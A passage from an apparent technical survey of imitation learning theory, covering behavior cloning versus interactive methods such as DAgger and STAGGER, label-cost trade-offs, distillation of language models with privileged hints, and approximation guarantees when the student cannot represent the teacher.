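*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) obtains a faster rate in problems small enough for the student to keep a table of every state. For any randomising teacher, the average loss falls almost as 1/n. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the table, which allows unbiased estimates of the teacher's probabilities, so that errors in the two directions cancel on average. The loss in a single training run can still be of order 1/√n, which is consistent with the slower rate. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based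 Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) takes the same view of the tabular result.

### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested whether the horizon matters in practice. They gave each student the same architecture as its teacher, so it could represent the teacher's policy, but trained it from random weights. They also scaled the rewards to keep the teacher's average return at about 1 for any episode length.

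In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. Its teacher was a small network with two layers of 64 units. The teacher for the Atari game Beamrider was a convolutional network that chose among nine actions from the screen image. Both teachers were deterministic. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the loss in Walker2d barely changed as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 decisions. In Beamrider it fell slightly, probably because longer episodes contain more labelled states.

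The results were different for Dyck, a bracket-matching task. A small transformer received a string of opening and closing brackets of three kinds and had to close the open ones in the correct order, with a reward of 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the loss rose with H, the number of brackets still to be written. Longer strings need a more complex policy, and therefore a larger policy class, so log|Π| grows with H. To check this explanation, the researchers used the size of the teacher's weights as a rough measure of complexity. This measure rose with H in Dyck and much less in a lane-changing game, where the loss also rose only mildly.

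These results support the theory for students as capable as their teachers, but they don't test smaller students. They also show that "no dependence on the horizon" holds only if the task stays equally difficult as episodes get longer. In real tasks, longer episodes are often harder.

An estimate of the Hellinger distance is also useful for monitoring a training run. In Walker2d, it tracked the student's return well. When the student trained with squared error instead of the logarithmic loss, some versions had almost the same validation loss but quite different returns, and the Hellinger distance still distinguished them.

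### Separate policies for each decision

The cloning bound depends on log|Π|, which stays modest if the student uses the same parameters at every decision. Nearly all practical systems do this, including transformers and driving networks that map each camera image to a steering angle. If the student instead uses a separate policy for each decision, as in Ross and Bagnell's first interactive algorithm, the number of possible combinations multiplies with every decision, and log|Π| grows in proportion to H.

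For a student of this kind, interaction does improve the guarantee. Foster and colleagues analyse a version of DAgger that uses the logarithmic loss, and its bound is of order u × (sum over h of log|Π_h|) / n, where Π_h is the set of policies available at decision h. Take H = 100, R = 100, u = 2, n = 10,000 and a log term of 5 at each decision. Without constants and smaller terms, the bounds are:

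| | Log-loss cloning | Log-loss DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One policy shared by all decisions | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| A separate policy for each decision | 5 | 0.1 |

Parameter sharing lowers the cloning bound by a factor of H but does not change the interactive bound. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues explain in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* that with sharing, each demonstration supplies H examples for one policy instead of one example for each of H policies. The error rate per decision can therefore be H times lower.

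The same paper proves that the gap exists when the student keeps a separate table for each decision. With |S| states, an interactive student can reduce its loss to the order of u|S|H/n, whereas on some problems any student that learns only from demonstrations loses on the order of |S|H²/n. The proof uses a bad state that the teacher never visits, where exactly one of at least H actions leads out. The teacher would recover at once, so u is small. The demonstrations never show how to recover, but an interactive student can ask the teacher.

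Interactive labels have this advantage only if the student can recover from mistakes. An earlier version of the construction, from Rajaraman and colleagues' 2020 paper, has a bad state with no way out. Interactive students also lose on the order of |S|H²/n there, so cloning is already optimal. A student that knows the environment's transition probabilities, for example from an exact simulator, can still improve on cloning without further queries to the teacher. For a deterministic teacher, the dependence on the horizon falls from H² to H^1.5.

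### Visiting states the teacher avoids

An interactive student can also seek out informative states. Suppose a side road always leads into fog. The teacher never takes it, so it doesn't appear in the demonstrations. DAgger's students won't take it either, because both candidate policies keep the car on the main road. A student that deliberately takes the side road and asks the teacher one question in the fog learns which of the two policies the teacher follows.

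Foster and colleagues prove that the saving can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a few exploratory episodes identify the teacher exactly, while both cloning and DAgger still lose on the order of H/n. They call the construction somewhat contrived. It also assumes that someone knows where the revealing state is and that visiting it is harmless. These conditions are easier to meet in a simulator than on a road.

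Interaction can also reduce what the student has to represent, as Viano and colleagues show for students that learn the teacher's values. This benefit is unrelated to the horizon.

### Paying for each label

All the bounds so far count episodes, so a demonstration of 1,000 decisions counts the same as 1,000 separate questions to the teacher. They also assume that the teacher labels every state an interactive student visits. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs the current student for one episode, picks one of the visited states at random, asks the teacher about it and updates the student before the next episode. At the end it returns one of its students, chosen at random.

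For a deterministic teacher, a class of B policies and N labels, STAGGER loses at most

u × H × [log B + 2 log(1/δ)] / N

One label per episode is often enough because labels from the same episode provide overlapping information. In the fog example, a thousand labels from a foggy drive provide no more information than one.

The comparison with cloning depends on C, the price of an interactive label divided by the price of one state and action in a demonstration. Li and Zhang expect C to be at least 1, since demonstrating a task is usually easier for a person than judging isolated moments of someone else's attempt. For the price of N interactive labels, a developer can buy CN/H demonstrations, which give a cloning bound of order R × H × log B / (CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is well below R/u.

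Suppose H = R = 1,000, u = 2 and the log term is 50. A thousand demonstrations contain a million labelled states and give a cloning bound of about 50, ignoring constants. At C = 1, the same budget provides a million interactive labels and gives a bound of 0.1. At C = 10, it provides 100,000 labels and gives a bound of 1. The bounds for the two methods are equal at C = 500. If the task instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and one bad step can ruin that answer completely, R and u are both 1 and interaction has no advantage even at C = 1.

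The calculation leaves out the resources needed to run the student. A million labels require a million episodes, or a billion decisions. Li and Zhang assume that running these episodes takes no resources, which may be reasonable in simulation but not for a physical robot.

Experiments compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated walking and running tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 1,000 decisions per episode and a deterministic teacher. At equal numbers of labels, STAGGER did better than cloning and varied less between runs. With half as many labels as cloning, it still matched or beat it on several tasks. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, the easier tasks. The theorem doesn't strictly cover these tasks because their actions are continuous.

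### Starting from demonstrations

STAGGER's early students are untrained, and in a dangerous environment they may never reach the states where the expert's labels would be useful. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that contradicts a set of demonstrations and then runs STAGGER with the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the guarantees for behavior cloning alone and STAGGER alone. When the student shares parameters, the current proof may add a factor of up to H to the cloning guarantee, though the researchers suspect this is avoidable.

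Combining demonstrations with interactive labels is sometimes far better than using either alone. Li and Zhang describe a teacher that drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal. Occasionally the car moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area. The teacher never visits the rest area, and the car can leave it only if the learner knows how.

- **Cloning** learns the cliff edge quickly, but the demonstrations contain little of the slope and nothing of the rest area, so the student gets stuck there.
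- **STAGGER** could learn the way out of the rest area from a single label, but its early students keep falling off the cliff before they reach it.
- **WARM-STAGGER** learns the edge from a few demonstrations and the way out of the rest area from a few questions.

With S states, WARM-STAGGER matches the teacher using an annotation budget of order S + C, ignoring logarithmic factors. Cloning can still lose a constant fraction of the return with a budget of order HS, as can STAGGER with one of order HSC. In a simulation with 200 cliff states, 1,000 slope states and 100 decisions per episode, a warm start from 800 demonstrated states clearly beat both alternatives. With only 200 demonstrated states, the student still had to explore the cliff edge before making progress.

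On the MuJoCo tasks, WARM-STAGGER spent an eighth, a quarter or half of its labels on demonstrations. When demonstration and interactive labels cost the same, it roughly matched STAGGER, except on Ant, where it did better. When interactive labels cost twice as much, a suitable split gave the best results across the four tasks, though the best split was not known in advance. The budgets were very small. With 400 labels on Hopper and Ant, even the cloning student received less than half of one demonstration at equal prices. The results therefore offer little guidance to developers who already have hundreds of demonstrations.

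### Prices when the teacher is a language model

When the teacher is a language model, it can score every token of a finished response in one pass, so additional labels from the same response take little extra compute. Much of the compute goes to generating new responses from the student.

Labels from one response also seem partly redundant. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters on its own responses to maths problems, using labels from a teacher with 4 billion. After the same number of updates, the student reached 38.4% accuracy with a random 80% of the teacher's token labels and 30.2% with all of them. When the student was as large as the teacher, a random 10% worked nearly as well as the full set. The smaller student probably could not represent its teacher, so the equal-size experiment is closer to the assumptions here.

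*When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) tested a compromise in which the untrained student generates a fixed set of responses once, then trains on the teacher's labels for them. This was often more accurate than generating new responses throughout training, and up to 11.4 times faster. Continued interaction helped only when the student's and teacher's most likely tokens already largely overlapped. A developer can measure that overlap before running the full procedure.

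### A decision rule

The type of teacher mainly determines how much data is needed. A deterministic teacher allows the fast 1/n rate. A developer who controls a randomising teacher can often make it deterministic by always taking its most probable action, as Foster and colleagues did for Beamrider. The student then copies that modified teacher, so the developer may want to check first that its return is still acceptable. If the randomness has to stay, the amount of data needed may grow with the inverse square of the target error, and neither demonstrations nor interactive labels avoid this in the worst case.

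Parameter sharing and price then decide between the methods:

| Payment | Student's parameters | Task | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per episode | Shared | Any | Log-loss cloning |
| Per episode | Separate for each decision | u well below R | Interactive labels |
| Per episode | Separate for each decision | u close to R | Log-loss cloning |
| Per label | Either | C well below R/u | STAGGER, with a warm start if early mistakes are dangerous |
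| Per label | Either | C near or above R/u | Log-loss cloning |

The two rows on payment per label rest on a theorem that covers only deterministic teachers. A noisy teacher can also change the comparison. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a result that matching the noise-free version of a noisy teacher can take a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the horizon.

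u is the hardest number to obtain. A developer who can measure rewards in a simulator can force a wrong action at various states, let the teacher take over and record the loss. Since u is a maximum, such tests can only underestimate it. Suppose the tests give u = 20 for a delivery robot with R = 1,000, and an interactive label costs five times as much as a demonstrated one. R/u is 50, so interactive labels are the better buy even if the true u is several times larger. If the robot works beside a staircase and u is closer to 500, R/u is only 2, below the price ratio of 5, so demonstrations are the better buy.

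## Testing whether the student can represent the teacher

Most of the bounds in the previous section assume that the student's policy class contains the teacher's policy. A developer can test this assumption with a few extra training runs before relying on a bound. The tests check whether some error would remain no matter how much data the developer added, and they help identify its cause.

### Measuring the error floor

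A first test is to train the student on increasing amounts of data. With few examples, the student can memorise them, so its training error is low and its error on fresh examples is high. As the dataset grows, the training error rises and the error on fresh examples falls, until both level off at about the same value. If that value is close to zero, the student can represent the teacher on the states in the dataset. If it is, for example, 8%, more examples of the same kind won't help.

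The developer can then widen the student. If the error floor drops from 8% to 3%, the original network was too small. If it barely changes, the student may lack information, or the training procedure may be at fault. To check the procedure, the developer can relabel the same states with a trained student's actions, then train a new student of the same architecture on those labels. The new student can represent these labels exactly, so a large remaining error suggests a problem with the procedure.

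The developer can next compare the student's error on the teacher's states with its error on its own. If the error is higher on the student's own states, the student may only have seen too few of them, so the developer should have the teacher label some and retrain. If the error on those states stays higher, the teacher's behaviour in them is harder to represent. Recovering from a skid, for example, may take finer control than driving straight. A higher error on the student's own states also raises ε_N in DAgger's bound.

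Finally, the developer can give the student the teacher's inputs for one trial run. Warrington, Lavington and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*, compared students with and without the teacher's inputs in a driving simulator. The teacher was a hand-written program whose inputs showed whether a child was about to run out from behind a parked truck. A student that received the same six numbers as the teacher quickly became nearly optimal, while one that saw only the camera image also learned quickly but often hit the child.

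| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More data | Error on fresh examples keeps falling | Too few examples |
| More data | Both errors level off above zero | An error floor, cause unknown |
| Wider student | Floor falls | Too little capacity |
| Student's own states, after retraining on them | Error stays higher than on the teacher's states | Recoveries are harder to represent |
| Teacher's inputs | Floor disappears | Missing information |
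| All of these | Floor remains | Poor training, missing actions or a teacher that randomises |

The trial with the teacher's inputs can mislead, because the student may do better simply because six numbers are easier to interpret than an image. A fairer trial keeps the image and adds only the hidden fact, in this case whether a child is behind the truck.

A teacher that randomises also complicates the results, because some of its disagreement with the student comes from its own randomness. If the teacher's probabilities are available, the developer can compare them directly with the student's. Otherwise, the developer can ask the teacher twice in exactly the same situation to see how much of the disagreement is due to that randomness.

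No finite test can show that the floor is exactly zero. If a student completes 300 fresh episodes without disagreeing with the teacher, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would disagree in fewer than about 1% of episodes.

### Two doors

Suppose that one of two doors, each equally likely, gives a reward of 1, the other gives nothing, and opening either door ends the episode. Only the teacher knows which door has the reward, but the student can look behind the doors first for a penalty of 0.1. The teacher never looks, because it would take the penalty to learn what it already knows.

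| Policy | Disagreements with the teacher per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0 | 1 |
| Student that guesses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Student that looks, then opens the right door | 1 | 0.9 |

Copying produces the student that guesses. Half the demonstrations open the left door and half the right, but the student sees the same starting state in all of them. If the student opens the left door with probability p, its average log loss is ½ log(1/p) + ½ log(1/(1 − p)). This is lowest at p = ½, where it is 0.693. More demonstrations or parameters would not lower this minimum. If the student could see which door has the reward, the loss would fall to zero.

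In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) prove the general rule that, if nothing else limits the student, the best copy averages the teacher's action probabilities over all the situations that look the same to the student. They call the resulting difference between student and teacher the imitation gap.

The DAgger bound still holds here. A wrong door loses 1, so u is 1, and for the guessing student, half a disagreement per episode gives a bound of 0.5, which equals its actual loss. For the student that looks, the bound is 1 but the actual loss is 0.1. Minimising disagreement therefore favours the guessing student, even though it loses more.

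The loss can be much larger than in this example. Warrington and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent can cross a frozen lake with one patch of weak ice or walk around it. The reward is −2 for each step, 20 for reaching the goal and −100 for falling through the ice. The teacher knows where the weak ice is and crosses directly, for a return of 10.66. The student can't see the weak ice and should walk around the lake, for a return of 4. When it imitates the teacher, it crosses anyway and gets an average return of −26.6.

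A student can recover some hidden information from past observations. A single camera image doesn't show how fast a drone is moving, but a sequence of images does. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), the teacher controls a drone using its exact state, while the student uses camera images and a network with memory. The student first learns from the teacher's labels through DAgger, as the teacher's share of the decisions falls from one half to zero over 1,000 training iterations. It then trains on rewards with reinforcement learning. A developer should therefore test a student with memory before blaming hidden information. Memory doesn't help in the two-door example, however, because the student's observations before it looks don't depend on which door gives the reward.

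### Why DAgger doesn't repair it

At the two doors, the student visits the starting state, so DAgger collects a label there. The label is "open left" in half the episodes and "open right" in the other half. Further rounds add more labels in the same proportions.

Suppose an untrained student happens to look. The teacher labels the state after looking, and the student learns to open whichever door it saw was correct. But the teacher's label for the state before looking is still to open a door, so the student never learns to look, no matter how many rounds of training it gets.

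DAgger can even do worse than cloning. Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, consider a robot searching for a coin that is equally likely to be in any of three closed boxes. Its teacher knows where the coin is, so in the demonstrations, a robot that starts towards the first box always continues to it. A cloned student therefore commits to one box and finds the coin a third of the time. With DAgger, the student also walks towards the first box when the coin is in another, and the teacher then labels turning around as the correct action. Since the teacher chooses to continue in only a third of the labels along that path, the student moves back and forth without reaching any box. In three simulated search tasks, Kim and colleagues found that cloning performed close to chance and DAgger failed entirely.

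They split the student's error into a part caused by limited capacity and a part caused by hidden information, and argue that DAgger increases the second part in every round. Their formula can't hold indefinitely for an error rate, because the increases would eventually add up to more than 1. In the two-door example, the error stays at one half. But their argument does explain why a student can get worse as DAgger moves it from states with consistent labels to states with conflicting ones.

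### Imitating only where the student can follow

ADVISOR, the method of Weihs and colleagues, uses the teacher's labels where the student can reproduce them and rewards elsewhere. A second output of the student's network, the auxiliary policy, trains purely by imitation. At each state, the method measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence d from the teacher to this policy. This is the average, over the teacher's actions, of the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the auxiliary policy's. The student then trains on

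w × (imitation loss) + (1 − w) × (reinforcement learning loss), with w = exp(−αd)

where α sets how quickly imitation gives way to reward.

In front of the two doors, the teacher gives one door probability 1 and the auxiliary policy gives it ½, so d is 0.693. With α = 5, w is 0.03, and the student learns almost entirely from reward, so it can learn to look. After it looks, the auxiliary policy can match the teacher, so w approaches 1 and the student learns mainly by imitation.

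Weihs and colleagues tested a harder version with several doors. The first door gives a reward of 1 but needs a code that the student can only find by trial and error. One of the other doors, chosen at random in each episode, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2. The student doesn't know which door that is, so its best policy is to enter the code, for a return of 1. ADVISOR reached 1, imitation alone got −0.59, and reinforcement learning alone got 0. The best of the other combinations of imitation and reward got −0.09.

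The advantage was smaller in realistic simulated buildings. ADVISOR succeeded at reaching a given position in 88.2% of episodes, compared with 79.0% for reinforcement learning and 76.7% for imitation. In the object-finding task, ADVISOR was ahead after a tenth of the training, but reinforcement learning finished slightly higher, at 31.6% against 29.9%.

ADVISOR requires rewards, so it gives up the main convenience of imitation. Where reward takes over from imitation, the bounds based on disagreement no longer apply, and the student has to discover good behaviour by exploring. The weight on imitation falls regardless of why the student fails to match the teacher, so a student that is merely too small also gets less imitation.

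### Training the teacher under the student's limits

Another option is to limit what the teacher can see, so that it has to search and its demonstrations include searching. Weihs and colleagues varied how far the teacher and the student could see in one of their grid worlds. Students became nearly optimal when both had the same range, but did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further.

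Warrington and colleagues keep the teacher's extra inputs but train it for the student's benefit. Their algorithm, A2D, repeats three steps:

1. Run a mixture of the teacher and the student, and record the episodes.
2. Adjust the teacher to raise the return that the student earns by copying it.
3. Train the student to imitate the adjusted teacher.

In the two-door example, a student gets a return of 0.5 if its teacher goes straight to the correct door and 0.9 if its teacher looks first. The second step therefore favours a teacher that looks, even though the teacher already knows which door is correct. On the frozen lake, A2D found the route around the ice. In the driving simulator, A2D avoided the collisions but took longer to train than plain imitation.

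Warrington and colleagues prove that an idealised version of A2D converges to the best policy possible with the student's inputs. The theorem assumes exact updates and a student that can represent any average of the teacher's behaviour it might need to copy. It therefore covers a student that lacks some of the teacher's information, but not one whose network is too small.

*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing et al., 2024) instead subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward, proportional to the teacher's KL divergence from the student. In the two-door example, going straight to the right door would earn the teacher 1 − 0.693λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. Looking first would earn 0.9, with no penalty once the student has learned to copy it. The teacher therefore prefers to look if λ is above about 0.144. To avoid generating a camera image at every step, a second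 network predicts the student's action from the teacher's inputs.

One test of the method used a simulated drone that had to avoid pillars. The teacher knew where the pillars were and flew without regard to where the camera pointed, but the student needed the camera to see them. All the teachers succeeded in more than 98% of flights. Students trained by behavioural cloning succeeded in 5%, students trained with DAgger in 8%, and students of the penalised teacher in 46%. With the penalty, the teacher learned to point the camera in the direction of flight.

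Most of that improvement came from having the teacher and student share the final layer of their networks. With the shared layer and no adaptation of the teacher, the student succeeded in 38% of flights. Adapting the teacher added eight points, but that gain is uncertain because each result averages only three training runs. The full method also outperformed DAgger on a second task, opening a drawer with a robot arm, though the paper's text gives success rates of 77% and 47%, while its table gives 88% and 34%.

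Both methods may reduce the teacher's return, as in the doors example, where it falls by 0.1. They also need rewards and a teacher that developers can retrain, so they don't work with a human expert or a model available only through a paid interface.

### Choosing when to ask and where to restart

Kim and colleagues leave the teacher unchanged. Their first algorithm, CritiQ, starts from a cloned student and collects the teacher's labels only in states that the teacher's demonstrations don't cover. A second network, trained to distinguish the teacher's states from the student's, identifies these states. In the search for the coin, the student walks to a box without receiving conflicting labels on the way. If the box is empty, the student is in a state that the teacher never reached, and the teacher's label directs it to another box. The student therefore learns to search the boxes one by one.

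This works because the student can try again after a wrong choice. At the two doors, a wrong choice ends the episode, so there is no later state for the teacher to label. CritiQ would still never learn to look, because the teacher's label before the student looks is always to open a door.

Their second algorithm, ReTRy, trains the student by reinforcement learning and uses the teacher to choose starting points. The teacher takes over from states the student has reached, and later practice episodes can start from the states the teacher then visits. Because the student learns from reward, it can learn to gather information by looking.

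In simulation, ReTRy solved nearly every episode of the three search tasks. Reinforcement learning without these restarts solved 65% of the block-pushing episodes and none in the other two tasks. CritiQ solved most episodes, but only 78% of those in the drawer search. On a real robot, CritiQ found the object in 8 of 12 drawer searches and ReTRy in all 12.

CritiQ depends on correctly identifying uncovered states, and its errors can still compound, as they do in cloning. ReTRy needs a reward and a simulator that can restart from chosen states, and it takes longer to train. The project page for *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers* shows that in the drawer search, CritiQ reached a medium level of searching within 100 minutes, while ReTRy took about 400 but eventually searched more thoroughly.

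Hidden information can also help without appearing in the labels. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that uses it only to estimate how good the student's actions are. The policy receives only the student's inputs, so it is not trained to copy behaviour it cannot reproduce, but the method again requires rewards.

### Language-model teachers with hints

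In on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the student's own model with extra text in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student writes a response from the problem alone, and the teacher scores every token. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) describes this teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed". At the start of training, the two have the same capacity and differ only because of the extra text.

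*PAST* (2026) proves that a perfect teacher of this kind may teach the student nothing. In the proof, a response is a string of T zeros and ones, and it is correct if all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit at random, so with T = 10 it succeeds 0.2% of the time. The teacher always succeeds when it writes a response itself. When it scores the student, it sees the student's complete response and assigns probability 1 to the last digit of that response at every position. But the student's last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever came before it, so the teacher's advice averages out to the 50/50 choice the student already makes, and training changes nothing. The student could succeed every time by repeating its first digit, but the teacher's scores never favour this.

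In practice, training with hints often helps at first. Robert and Qader report that one small model reached 43.9% on a 2025 mathematics competition but fell to 41.1% by the end of training. The drop is less than one question on a 30-question test, but they also review work in which models trained to reason at length lost up to 17%. The main warning sign is collapse, in which the model produces an increasingly narrow range of solutions. An average score can hide collapse, so they recommend also tracking how often at least one of several attempts succeeds.

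Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *DOPD* when they distilled models with hints. When only the teacher or only the student had the hints, accuracy rose slightly faster than in ordinary on-policy distillation, then declined as the student's probabilities became concentrated on fewer tokens. Giving hints to both removed the difference in information but improved the student less than ordinary distillation did. They use the term "privilege illusion" for an apparent advantage that comes only from the hints.

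Their remedy applies the trial with the teacher's inputs token by token. For each token the student writes, they give both models the hint and compare the probabilities the models assign to that token. A large difference suggests that the teacher is more capable at that point, and a small one suggests that its advantage came from the hint. When they trained without the 20% of tokens with the largest differences, they lost about half the improvement at step 100. Leaving out the 20% with the smallest differences had almost no effect.

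DOPD trains strongly on tokens where the difference is large and the teacher is the more confident model, and lightly on the others. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, it raised the student's average score on eight benchmarks from 39.1 to 51.4. Ordinary on-policy distillation reached 43.9, and the teacher scored 52.8 without hints. Some of the improvement may come from the hints, because a third model, GPT-5.4, wrote them. The method also takes extra computation, because both models must score each response with the hint.

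Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, train the teacher to stay close to the student. Their method, π-Distill, uses one network for both roles. The teacher receives hints taken from a stronger model's successful actions and is trained to maximize reward minus a penalty for differing from the student. The student, which doesn't receive the hints, learns from the teacher's responses. On travel planning and simulated customer service, π-Distill did better than fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. It needs a reward, and because the two roles share a network, it doesn't shrink a large model into a smaller one.

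The content of the hint matters too. In a simple experiment in *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015), the teacher saw only the relevant features of each example. Distillation helped when the same features were relevant in every example, but not when they changed between examples. A hint that describes a general method may therefore transfer better than one that gives the answer to a single problem. In *EvoOPD* (2026), a related approach, the teacher comments only on mistakes in the student's response and withholds the final answer, and the extra training applies only to the tokens around each mistake.

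A developer can check whether a hint caused an improvement by removing or replacing it. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) describes such a test for physics problems. One teacher is given the correct formula, another only the student's prompt, and a third a formula for a different mechanism. If all three produce equally good students, the correct formula added nothing, even if every student improved.

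## What can be guaranteed when the student cannot match the teacher

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by walking along a ledge or by taking a detour. The teacher always takes the ledge and crosses its ten steps safely. The student has worse balance and slips with probability 0.1 at each step of the ledge. The penalty is 50 for a fall and 2 for the detour.

| Policy | Chance of reproducing the teacher's episode | Expected loss |
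|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 0 |
| Student on the ledge | 34.9% | 32.6 |
| Student on the detour | 0% | 2 |

The closest copy of the teacher walks along the ledge, falls in 65% of episodes and loses about 33 on average. Its distribution over episodes is also closer to the teacher's than that of the student on the detour. The total variation distance is 0.651 for the ledge and 1 for the detour, and the squared Hellinger distance is 0.819 for the ledge and 2 for the detour. The ledge distances are the same as on the two-state road. As in the example with two doors, interactive labels wouldn't help, because the teacher never recommends the better route. The ledge becomes the better route only if the student's chance of slipping is below about 0.4% per step.

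Copying closely and earning a high return are different aims here, and the available guarantees differ in which one they address.

### The approximation ratio

Rohatgi and colleagues study how closely a student can copy a teacher that is outside the student's policy class. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the teacher's and the student's distributions over episodes. With unlimited data, the learned student's error is at most the approximation ratio, C_apx, times the error of the best policy in the class.

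For log-loss cloning, they prove a ratio of about

C_apx ≈ H × log W / δ

δ is again the probability of failure, and W is the largest factor by which the teacher's probability for an action can exceed the probability under a policy in the class. If the teacher always brakes at a red light and some policy in the class brakes there with probability 0.01, W is at least 100. With H = 1,000, W = 100 and δ = 0.05, the ratio is about 92,000, ignoring constants. A squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2, so the guarantee holds trivially unless the best copy's error is below about 0.00002.

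This is a sharp change from the realizable case, where the bound on the Hellinger distance doesn't depend on the horizon at all.

### How one episode can outweigh thousands

An example shows where the factors come from. A deterministic teacher makes 1,000 decisions per drive, and one drive in a thousand is foggy. The policy class contains two students. Student C copies the teacher perfectly in clear weather, but in fog it chooses the teacher's action with probability 0.01 at each decision. Student D chooses the teacher's action with probability 0.996 at each decision in all weather.

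| | Student C | Student D |
|---|---|---|
| Drives with at least one disagreement | 0.1% | 98.2% |
| Squared Hellinger distance from the teacher | 0.002 | 1.73 |
| Average log loss per drive | 4.61 | 4.01 |

Student C is by far the better copy, but log-loss cloning selects student D even with unlimited data. On a foggy drive, each of the 1,000 actions adds log 100 to student C's loss, for a total of H × log W, or about 4,605. This outweighs the small losses that student D accumulates over more than a thousand clear drives. Student D's error is 865 times student C's, a factor close to H.

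The factor 1/δ arises because cloning's choice depends on whether the sample happens to include a foggy drive. With only 100 recorded drives, there is a 90% chance that none is foggy, and cloning then picks student C. In the other 10% of cases, a single foggy drive is enough to make it pick student D. If fog were half as common, student C's error and the chance of a bad choice would both halve, but student D's error would stay the same. The ratio of student D's error to student C's therefore doubles when the failure probability halves.

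If a policy gives zero probability to an action the teacher occasionally takes, W is infinite. A single recording of that action then rules the policy out, however good it is otherwise, and the approximation ratio is unbounded. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the dependence on H and W remains even with unlimited data, and that cloning can avoid the factor 1/δ only if it uses more episodes.

### Limiting the influence of one episode

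The factor 1/δ is the easiest to remove. A developer splits the recordings into about 2 log(2/δ) equal parts, trains a separate student on each part in the first half, and uses the remaining data to choose among them. For δ = 0.05, this means about eight parts and four students. If each part has 100 drives, the chance that all four students turn out like student D is less than 0.01%. The ratio falls to about H × log W, or 4,600 in the earlier example.

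The method for choosing between the students is the ρ-estimator, a technique from statistics. It compares two policies on a recorded episode through x, the probability the first policy gives to the whole sequence of actions divided by the probability the second gives to it. Log-loss training would add −log x, which has no upper limit. The ρ-estimator adds

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. Each candidate gets a total score against every rival, and the estimator picks the candidate whose worst score is lowest. A foggy drive now counts at most 1 against student C, while each clear drive counts 0.76 in its favour, so student C wins easily.

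If the ρ-estimator is applied to the whole policy class instead of four finalists, the approximation ratio is a constant that does not depend on H or W. The method needs only recordings, because the environment's transition probabilities cancel out of x. But it has to find the candidate whose worst comparison with any other candidate is least bad, and a class of a million policies contains about 500 billion pairs. The researchers consider this search impractical for a neural network, so they treat the ρ-estimator as a benchmark for what the data would allow if computation were not a limit.

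A developer who can read the teacher's probabilities, as is often possible when distilling a language model, can also deal with an infinite W. The smoothed log loss replaces the student's probability for each recorded action with

(1 − λ) × student's probability + λ × teacher's probability

during training. The mixture is never smaller than λ times the teacher's probability, so W is effectively at most 1/λ. Rohatgi and colleagues set λ to 1/(H²n). With H = 1,000 and 10,000 episodes, 1/λ is 10 billion, but its logarithm is only 23. The ratio is then of order H × log(Hn) / δ for any policy class. Smoothing is useful when some policies give the teacher's actions almost no probability. It wouldn't rescue student C, whose W is already only 100.

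Averaging the probabilities of whole episodes instead of single actions limits the loss further. A foggy drive then adds at most log 2, so student C averages 0.0007 per drive and student D 0.675. Like the ρ-estimator, this version has a constant ratio, but it doesn't need to compare rivals. It is still hard to optimise, because the training signal from an episode shrinks in proportion to the student's probability of producing it, and an untrained student has almost no chance of producing a thousand correct actions in a row.

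### The barrier for step-by-step learners

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in general, a better loss function on single actions can't avoid the factor H. Their theorem covers any learner that chooses its policy for each decision in turn, using the teacher's policy up to that decision and its own earlier choices. The learner knows the teacher's probabilities exactly, so the error does not come from a lack of data, but it must return a policy from the class. For some classes with separate policies for each decision, every such learner has an approximation ratio of at least order H.

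The best early compromise can depend on later decisions. Suppose a student has to make a mistake at the first junction on either rainy drives or snowy ones, each of which make up 1% of all drives. At the second junction, it can copy the teacher in snow but not in rain. Making the first mistake in rain leaves 1% of drives with a mistake, because both mistakes happen on the same drives, while making it in snow leaves 2%. A learner that has to settle the first junction before considering the second can't tell which choice is better.

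The theorem also applies to some interactive methods, including Forward, an early algorithm that trains a separate policy for each decision on the states reached by the earlier policies. Forward can't go back and change those earlier policies, whereas DAgger revises early decisions when it retrains. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interactive algorithms outside their definition can overcome the barrier.

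In the construction behind the theorem, the best copy's error is 2^−H. For H = 10 that is about 0.001, and ten times as much is only about 0.01. For H = 1,000, both errors are too small to matter. The theorem therefore rules out a better general ratio but doesn't show that step-by-step learners lose much in practice. The weakness of the ordinary log loss is better established because it appears at realistic error rates, as with students C and D.

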